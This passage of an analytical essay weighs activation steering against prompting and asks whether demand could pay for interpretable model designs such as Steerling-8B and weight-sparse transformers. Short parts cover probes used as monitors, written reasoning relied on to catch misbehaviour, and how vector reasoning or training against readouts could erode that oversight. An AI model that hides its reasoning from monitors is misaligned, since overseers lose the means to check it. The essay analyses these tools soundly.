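| LoReFT, which trains small edits to activations | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.714 | Not tested |
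| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own steering method | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Steering with a difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Steering with an SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Steering with SAE features, the kind Goodfire sold access to, did much worse than prompting. Prompting improved greatly on the larger model, while SAE steering hardly improved. This weakens the case for selling steering for frontier models, which follow instructions far better than Gemma-2-9B does.

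The same study found that activations were much more useful for detecting concepts than for steering. Simple probes and differences between average activations detected concepts slightly better than a language model that read the text. So the success of probes as monitors doesn't imply that steering will work.

AxBench has weaknesses as a guide for businesses. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained, and that its instructions were sampled rather than designed to test particular concepts. Few companies need an assistant to work an unrelated topic into every answer. The benchmark also provides little evidence about suppression, which is the more promising use.

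### Better features still lose to prompts

The labels partly explain the poor SAE scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels they used often described single words and missed broader ideas. If a feature labelled "mortgages" actually responds to the word "rate", steering with it will work poorly.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to test SAEs more fairly. They matched features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the best matches, and chose a separate strength for each feature. SAE steering then roughly matched AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, but prompts also scored higher with these simpler labels and remained ahead. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an open imitation of Golden Gate Claude, careful SAE steering also beat AxBench's poor SAE result but not a simple system prompt.

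Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in production. They also note that prompting is hard to match because developers train models to respond to prompts.

Fine-tuning can score much higher than it did in AxBench, so matching AxBench's LoRA result isn't much of an achievement. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with AxBench's 0.641. In the same experiment, a "shift adapter", which adds trained shifts to the activations, scored 0.867. Trained steering can therefore come close to good fine-tuning, although it still scored lower.

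### Steering that imitates a prompt

The most serious challenge to AxBench's conclusion comes from *Steer Like the LLM*, by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs. Ordinary steering changes the activations at every token by the same amount. A prompt also changes a model's activations, so they ran the same text through a model with and without a prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt had changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

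Their method adjusts the push for each token:

h′ = h + αλ(h)v

The new term, λ(h), is the output of a small probe that reads the token's activations. If α is 2 and the probe gives 1.5 for one token and 0 for the next, the steering strength is 3 for the first token and 0 for the second. In the best version for AxBench, the researchers trained a direction and a probe at every layer to make the steered activations match those produced by successful prompts.

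This version scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, higher than AxBench's prompts on both. In Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison, HyperSteer, a 2025 method in which a second network computes the intervention from a written instruction, had also narrowly beaten the prompts, with 0.742 and 1.091. So prompting no longer beats every known steering method on AxBench.

But steering's lead over prompts shrank from 19% on the smaller model to 4% on the larger one. On the smaller model, the steered answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. Any lead may disappear on a model hundreds of times larger.

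Results on other tasks were mixed. Steering beat prompts on all three models in a test of personality traits, though by only about a point on two of them. The traits were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, which a bank would want to avoid. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of formatting instructions, such as how many sections to write, with the best steering method and 85.7% with a prompt. Some of those instructions contain a number, which is hard to express as a single steering direction.

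Prompting and steering together did better than either alone. On the same format test, adding one version of the method to the prompt raised success from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. Another model, Phi-3 Mini, improved from 72.5% to 89.8% but became slightly less coherent. This supports Goodfire's more modest claim that steering enhances prompting rather than replacing it.

It gives much less support to the idea of zero-data fine-tuning. On AxBench, Heyman and Vandeputte used 72 training examples for each concept. Their method learns its own directions and doesn't need a library of named features, so a company could use it without understanding the model any better. Removing a prompt also saves little money. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the average steering prompt was 93 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, adding one to a million messages would cost $93.

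### Emotion, truthfulness and long conversations

Xenos and colleagues worked on another weakness of ordinary steering. If a bank collects examples of friendly answers and most happen to be about mortgages, the difference between averages will reflect both friendliness and mortgages, and the steered assistant may bring up mortgages with a customer who has lost a card. In a small experiment with a deliberate imbalance of this kind, one standard method lost 46% of its score, while the researchers' method, which filters out variation that the target concept shares with other concepts, lost 12%.

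Tests on three models of eight or nine billion parameters compared this method with prompts. Prompts still scored higher on AxBench, by 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama and 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma. Steering did better on all three models in tests of emotion, personality and truthfulness. On Gemma, for instance, it scored 89.4 out of 100 for emotion, compared with 76.7 for a prompt.

However, the prompts may have been weak. They were short instructions, such as to focus on incorporating a concept throughout the responses, while the researchers tuned the steering separately for each concept. On the truthfulness test, Gemma scored 71.9 with the prompt, 79.5 with neither prompt nor steering, and 92.2 with steering. An engineer would rewrite a prompt that lowered the score. Steering might well have beaten a better prompt too, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

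For businesses, the most interesting result is that steering held up better than a system prompt in long conversations. Over 20 turns, the share of replies that were fluent and still expressed the concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with steering. This is plausible because a prompt gets further from the latest reply as a conversation grows, while steering is applied at every token. But the measure didn't include whether the replies answered the user's questions, and a company using prompts could repeat its instruction every few turns. The test used five concepts on one model, so it justifies a larger study but gives companies little reason to buy anything.

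### Following the curve

Balsam used the days of the week to explain Ember's narrow "sweet spot". Models seem to place the days on a circle, so a straight push from Monday to Friday leaves that circle.

Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Friday is four-sevenths of the way around, at about (−0.90, −0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, −0.22), close to the centre and far from every day. Halfway from Monday to Friday along the circle, going through the days in order, is (−0.22, 0.97), which is exactly Wednesday. An engineer who steers along the circle therefore keeps the activations close to ones the model normally produces, while steering along the straight line passes through activations that don't correspond to any day.

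Engineers can find such a curve by collecting examples of each point on it, averaging the activations for each point, and fitting a curve through the averages. Balsam said on The Cognitive Revolution that models arrange emotions around a wheel according to how pleasant and how intense they are. He said that steering along the wheel consistently adjusts the emotion of a model's answers to almost any input, whereas turning up Ember's feature for sadness worked only sometimes. Goodfire has also used curves to control the number of blades in a propeller-shaped part of a protein, which it had struggled to do with straight lines.

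Balsam compared curved steering with straight steering, not with prompting. A prompt is an obvious alternative for controlling the emotion of a chatbot's reply. The protein example may be commercially stronger, because a model trained on proteins doesn't necessarily take instructions in English, so prompting may not be an option for the laboratory using it.

Even so, better steering isn't Balsam's final goal. He said that "steering is cheating as a solution", though it is excellent proof that a mechanism matters. He gave the example of asking models who should drive home when one person has had four drinks and everyone else has had eight. The models consistently chose the person who had had four. A Goodfire researcher traced the error to a neuron that responded to the number of drinks, but too weakly. Turning the neuron up fixed the answer without side effects. Balsam would prefer a model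 in which the neuron had responded strongly enough to begin with.

Goodfire is therefore trying to change what models learn, as in its work on Ai2's preference training. Once it has traced an unwanted feature to particular training examples, it can remove those examples or penalise the model for learning the feature. Balsam said the two approaches had roughly the same benefits and side effects. Goodfire has also combined targeted training with a method for splitting a model's weights into parts to remove a model's German while keeping its Dutch.

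### Guide Labs' evidence

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B, the model behind Clarity, so that users could steer it through named concepts.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and had a language model grade the results. Steering raised the average score for including the concept from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The harmonic mean of the two steered scores was 0.997. This number isn't comparable to the best AxBench results, though it is close to them, because Nguyen used different concepts, a different judge and two scores instead of three.

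Nguyen also didn't test a prompt. This was understandable in February 2026, because that version of Steerling-8B had not been trained to follow instructions. Clarity uses a version that has, so Guide Labs could now compare steering with prompting.

For adding concepts, Plant and Guo have already conceded that a reworded prompt often does the job. Their stronger claim is about suppression.

The main evidence for that claim is in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). Without any intervention, Steerling-8B gave harmful answers to 80% of a set of harmful prompts. Guide Labs cut this to 29% by suppressing concepts and copying the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that". The company says this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of Llama, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from differences between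 the models.

Imposing the pattern for "I cannot help with that" on every message would make the bank's assistant refuse harmless requests too. To use the pattern selectively, the bank needs a way to detect harmful messages, and once it has one, ordinary software can send the refusal. Guide Labs doesn't report how often its interventions made the model refuse harmless requests. Suppressing a concept is more interesting because it could leave the rest of an answer intact, but the 29% figure doesn't separate its effect from that of the copied refusal.

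### What stands in a buyer's way

A company that wanted to steer an assistant would first have to find the right features, but *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that a standard SAE is not guaranteed to learn a particular concept. The paper's solution is to assign certain features to chosen concepts during training. This made steering more precise and harmed the text less, but it requires labelled examples of every chosen concept.

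Because features don't carry over, the company would have to repeat this work for each new model. Suppose it steers 20 features, and an engineer needs a day to find and test each one. If it changes models twice a year, it will spend 40 days a year on steering.

Most companies can't apply feature steering to the closed models they use. No frontier developer publicly lists a price for access to activations, so a bank can't simply order feature steering for Claude, GPT or Gemini. Anthropic has come closest to offering it publicly, with an interface for experiments, accessible only by application, and with *Golden Gate Claude*, which is no longer available.

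### A fair test

An inference host could settle much of this by comparing the methods on a current open-weight model with real customers. It would choose ten jobs that businesses want done, such as preventing a bank's assistant from recommending investments over a long conversation. For each job, one team would spend 20 hours writing the best prompt it could, with an output filter if that helped. A second team would spend 20 hours on fine-tuning, and a third would spend 20 hours combining a prompt with steering, since customers would have no good reason to give up prompts in order to steer.

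The host would assign conversations to the three versions at random. Reviewers who didn't know which version they were reading would check whether the assistant had done the job, answered the customer and avoided new mistakes on other subjects. If prompts succeeded 90% of the time, the host would need about 1,350 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 93%. The host would then switch to a newer model and record how many hours each team needed to match its earlier results.

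For a bank with 100,000 conversations a month and an average cost of £20 per failure, raising the success rate from 90% to 93% would save £60,000 a month, easily enough to pay an engineer to maintain the steering. But if the prompt team could achieve the same improvement with another 20 hours of rewording, the bank would have little reason to pay for access to the model's internals.

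## What a readable architecture costs and whether demand could pay for it

A customer can switch off a probe without changing anyone else's model. A readable architecture is a bigger commitment because the developer has to choose it before training, and everyone who uses the model then bears the cost, including people who never look inside it. Demand can change architectures only if it covers that cost, which depends mostly on how much of the model people need to be able to read.

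### Steerling-8B's readable last step

An ordinary language model ends with a simple calculation. Its layers produce a list of activations, h, and a final set of weights turns h into a score for every token the model might write next. Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model behind Clarity, first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, combines known concepts from a library of 33,732 that Guide Labs compiled and named before training. The second, u, combines 101,196 discovered concepts, which emerged during training without names. The third, ε, is whatever k and u do not reproduce. Because the final calculation is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions, and a user can split the contributions of k and u by concept.

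Suppose the bank's assistant gives the word "refund" a score of 10. Known concepts such as banking and complaints contribute 5, discovered concepts contribute 3.4, and the leftover contributes 1.6, so the concepts together account for 84% of the score. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that its model averages a little over 84% on text kept out of the training data.

That percentage includes the discovered concepts, so it overstates how much of each prediction passes through concepts that somebody has named. It also covers only the last step. Steerling-8B might show a loan officer that its concept "Risk and Danger" contributed to a refusal. But the 32 layers that activated the concept are much like those of any other transformer, and the list of concepts doesn't show why they activated it for this applicant. Steerling-8B can also estimate which words of the prompt mattered most, which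 helps but leaves out the steps between those words and the concept.

Guide Labs would have preferred to do without the leftover pathway, but kept it after training two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, one with the pathway and one without. According to its June 2026 technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the model with the pathway scored 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, and the other scored about 31%.

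The experiment with two separately trained models is the better guide to the effect of a fully readable last step, and it showed a substantial loss in performance. The February release seems to contradict this, since it found that removing the leftover made little difference on several tests. But Guide Labs removed the leftover from a finished model whose training had randomly switched that pathway off some of the time, so the model had already adapted to working without it.

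### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. It adds about 3.5% to the computation for each token, by Guide Labs' own formula. Guide Labs expects the layer's share of the parameters to fall below 1% in a frontier model, because the rest of the model would grow much faster.

That projection is for the same library of concepts, but Guide Labs hopes to have millions of concepts eventually. The part of the layer that handles known concepts grows in proportion to their number, so a million known concepts would make that part about 30 times larger. Someone also has to label the training data. Guide Labs built software that extracted topics from millions of documents, merged them into the library, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. A developer could reuse the labels for many models but would have to pay for them once.

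The bigger question is how much ability the design gives up. Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling-8B, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, beats Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on average despite using less computation. The table separates the two mathematics tests from the five others. Guide Labs took the other models' scores from their developers' reports, so the testing conditions may have differed.

| Model | Average of five general tests | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Average of all seven |
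|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 61.8 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.0 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 64.3 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.1 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.9 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's lead over the two older models comes almost entirely from school maths. The model scored only 14.0 on that test before a final stage of training on 150 billion tokens, about a tenth of which came from a maths collection. The comparison mainly reflects improvements in how developers choose training data since 2023, when Llama 2 came out, so it doesn't show that a readable design barely hurts performance.

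The comparison with the stronger models doesn't show that a readable architecture greatly lowers scores, either, because every other model that Guide Labs compared used between 2 and 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B is also a diffusion model, which fills in blanked-out tokens in blocks instead of writing them strictly one at a time, and this could have raised or lowered its scores. A buyer in late 2026 would want a comparison with current models of the same size, which are probably further ahead, since the newest models in Guide Labs' table date from around the start of 2025.

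A fairer test is to train two models on the same data and change only the concept layer. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reports this comparison at three sizes, for both diffusion models and ordinary ones that write token by token. The readable models' average scores on five tests almost matched their counterparts' throughout training, especially at the larger sizes. This is the best evidence that the design reduces performance very little.

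However, a small gap in quality can take a lot of computation to close. In Guide Labs' experiments, an ordinary model's loss, which measures its error at predicting text, fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.06. A model whose loss is higher by a fraction g therefore needs this many times as much computation to catch up:

(1 + g)^(1/0.06)

If a readable model's loss is 1% higher than a standard model's, it needs about 18% more computation to match it. If its loss is 5% higher, it needs about 2.25 times as much. Even when the two models' loss curves nearly overlap on a chart, the extra computation needed could be several times the concept layer's 3.5%.

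Guide Labs describes the performance penalty for readability as a small fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. Its fitted curves are more favourable than that. They show readable models improving faster than ordinary ones, which, taken literally, means they would eventually overtake them. Guide Labs attributes the faster improvement to the burden the concept library places on the smallest models. The library makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has only 10 million, so those models start out unusually bad and the curve looks steeper.

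The largest training runs behind these curves used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's computation, and at 8 billion parameters Guide Labs compares its model only with other developers' models. Training an otherwise identical model with an ordinary architecture would resolve much of this uncertainty. Steerling-8B's training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $320,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

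Guide Labs has better evidence that models stay readable as they grow. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) found that larger models separated known from discovered concepts more cleanly, and that more training data brought concepts closer to their human labels. These trends predicted three of Steerling-8B's four readability scores fairly well and underestimated the fourth. A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises the general concern that training a model against its own readouts may make them less reliable.

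A new design can also cause unexpected problems in training. During Steerling-8B's main training run, its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak, and the known and discovered concepts began to overlap. Guide Labs had not predicted either problem from its tests on smaller models, although it attributed the first to the diffusion training, not the concept layer. The final stage of training largely repaired the damage and brought the steering score roughly level with what prompting had achieved on the earlier version. A frontier developer would take the same kind of risk on a far more expensive run. Guide Labs had not announced a larger successor by the end of October 2026.

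### Making the whole computation readable

OpenAI has tried a much more ambitious design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. They gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections for a person to trace.

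They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about one-sixteenth the size of the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit needed only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another registers which kind of mark opened it, and a later step copies that information to the place where the quotation closes.

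Circuits like these allow the sort of debugging that Ho wants for engineers. One model's circuit for choosing how to close a list averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did when they tried one. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. But each circuit took a researcher roughly a day to understand, and the tasks had only two possible answers.

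The weight-sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters.

A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that weight-sparse training still takes substantially more computation than ordinary training, and they repeated the size limit. Other researchers have built on the idea without removing the obstacle. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain many of the surviving weights individually. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tries to narrow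 the efficiency gap with a design that makes the activations sparse instead of the weights.

OpenAI's more practical idea is to train a sparse model as a companion to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues added "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They suggest training a companion only on a narrow subject, such as deception. If that worked, a developer could pay for a readable companion only for the subjects that mattered and keep selling its ordinary model. Even this research might therefore produce a tool instead of a new architecture for customers.

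### Written reasoning as a readable design

Written reasoning is by far the most widely used readable design. Developers adopted it because models answer hard problems better when they work through them in text first. Nobody had to pay a premium for legibility, and most developers hid the text from customers. A readable design can therefore spread very quickly when it also gives better results, but developers may abandon it just as quickly if an unreadable one works better.

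Guide Labs doesn't think a model's written reasoning is enough, since it may not match the model's computation. But developers still rely on this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and it costs nothing extra when the model would write it anyway.

A model could instead reason in internal vectors, feeding its activations back in as the next input after each step without turning them into a word. This would keep information that a word discards. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while 4,096 activations of 16 bits each take up 65,536 bits. Much of that space may be useless, but a model that could use even a little of it might reason in fewer steps. In 2024, researchers at Meta demonstrated the approach on a small model with a method called Coconut, which beat written reasoning on some logic puzzles but did worse on school maths.

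Vector reasoning doesn't seem to have replaced text in the main commercial products, since their developers were still summarising or encrypting reasoning text in 2026. But models like Claude Mythos 5.2 rely less on written reasoning as they get better at solving problems without it, and this improvement didn't require a switch to vectors.

If reasoning in vectors did become clearly more efficient than reasoning in text, a developer that kept using text would be paying for readability for the first time. For example, if vectors halved the cost of a good answer, text would cost twice as much, and someone would have to think readability was worth the difference.

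### What buyers would have to pay

Suppose a share s of a developer's revenue comes from buyers who want a readable model and would pay a premium p for one. Making the whole product line readable would raise revenue by a fraction s × p, so the design pays for itself only if it costs less than that. If these buyers provide 10% of revenue and would pay 20% extra, the design must cost less than 2% of revenue.

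A hypothetical developer has revenue of $1 billion a year and spends $400 million on computing to serve customers and $200 million on computing to train models. The premium brings in $20 million. A design that raised all of its computing costs by 3.5%, like the extra calculation in Steerling-8B, would cost $21 million, slightly more than the premium. A 1% increase would cost $6 million, which the premium would easily cover. If the design also made the model slightly worse, and the developer needed 18% more computing to compensate, the cost would be $108 million.

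Besides earning a premium, readability might attract customers who now avoid AI, as Amodei expects. If they brought in another $50 million of revenue, and the developer kept 40% of it after costs, the gain would double to $40 million. The developer might also save money on debugging its own training runs. But it would lose some existing customers if the model's answers got slower or worse, and in this example only one buyer in ten wants readability.

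Alternatively, the developer could sell a separate readable line only to the buyers who want it. Serving them costs $40 million of the $400 million, so a $20 million premium could cover a 50% increase in that cost, compared with an increase of about 3% if the whole product line were readable. But a separate line needs its own training. If the readable design raised the cost of serving these buyers by 10%, or $4 million, the developer would have $16 million a year left to train and maintain a second model. That would be far too little for a second frontier model if the first takes most of a $200 million training budget.

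A larger developer wouldn't necessarily find this easier. One with 40 times the revenue would collect 40 times the premium, but if its frontier models also cost 40 times as much to train, it would face the same problem. Size helps only if buyers who want a readable model will accept a smaller or older one.

A small readable model is much easier to pay for. If chips cost the assumed $2 an hour, $1.6 million of sales at a 20% premium would cover the chips for a training run like Steerling-8B's. Labelled data, staff and failed experiments would add a lot to the cost, but a company could still recover the total from a modest number of lenders or laboratories. Guide Labs could therefore build a viable business without affecting how OpenAI or Google designs its main models.

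The 20% premium in these calculations is optimistic, because no buyer is publicly known to pay that much extra for a readable model. If the premium were 5%, the limit for the whole product line would be 0.5% of revenue, or $5 million.

### Waiting instead of paying

A developer that can't charge more for a readable model could accept that it will be somewhat behind. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a readable design costs k times as much as an ordinary one for the same score, it should reach today's cost after this many years:

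ln k / ln 13

The table applies this to several costs. It also shows what the invented developer would pay to make its whole product line readable without any delay, and the premium it would need from buyers who provide 10% of its revenue.

| Computing cost compared with an ordinary design | Extra cost per year | Premium needed | Delay instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times | $6 million | 6% | About a day |
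| 1.035 times | $21 million | 21% | 5 days |
| 1.18 times | $108 million | 108% | 3 weeks |
| 2 times | $600 million | 600% | 3 months |
| 10 times | $5.4 billion | 5,400% | 11 months |
| 100 times | $59.4 billion | 59,400% | Nearly 2 years |

Moderately expensive designs look much more realistic if buyers can accept an older model instead of paying a higher price. Hardly any buyer would pay seven times the usual price for a readable model, but a bank that wants an assistant to answer questions about fees might happily use one that is three months behind if it already answered those questions well. The delay would matter much more to a software company that wants the best available coding model, and it would remain a problem because the readable model would never catch up.

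The formula assumes that ordinary and readable designs improve equally fast. They might not, since most of the industry's researchers and chip designers work on ordinary models. If a readable design starts out twice as expensive as an ordinary one and its costs fall only 8-fold a year, it will be more than five times as expensive after two years. Readable designs could also improve faster than ordinary ones if they are easier to debug, or if a few engineers find savings that nobody has looked for yet in a young design.

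Epoch AI's estimate is also an average of the prices for using models, which depend on competition and chips as well as on design. Some prices have fallen much faster. In January 2025, answering questions well enough to score 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At that rate, a design that cost ten times as much would mean a delay of about six months instead of eleven.

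Even a delay of two or three years is too optimistic for weight-sparse models, because the calculation assumes that a developer with enough money could build a readable frontier model today. Nobody yet knows how to keep a sparse model readable at anything like that size.

### Whether ordinary networks are readable enough

Developers would have little reason to pay for a readable architecture if ordinary networks were already readable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly are. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. This estimate counts positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron can have a different job for each. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated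 concepts at the same time.

The standard view is that models pack many unrelated concepts into overlapping sets of neurons. OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models starts from this view. Gao and colleagues write that neurons in ordinary models activate in unpredictable patterns that don't match human concepts. Guide Labs gives the same reason for building its concept layer. Anthropic's finding can partly reconcile the two sides, because a neuron might respond to several different things across all the text on the internet but to only one of them in a given sentence.

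If Cammarata is right, finding out what is active inside an ordinary model becomes much easier, but tracing a whole decision would still be difficult. If an explanation passes through 20 neurons, and each independently has a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 do is about 12%. An engineer also needs to know what the connections between neurons do, and here the evidence favours sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that a large fraction of single weights can be explained in sparse models but not in ordinary ones.

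Goodfire and Guide Labs both have a commercial interest in the answer. But a readable architecture could lose its market even if its proponents are right about the science. A buyer who would pay 20% extra for a readable model might pay 15% extra for an ordinary one with reliably labelled neurons. The new architecture would then be worth only the remaining 5%, or $5 million a year to the invented developer, which is less than the cost of a 1% increase in computing.
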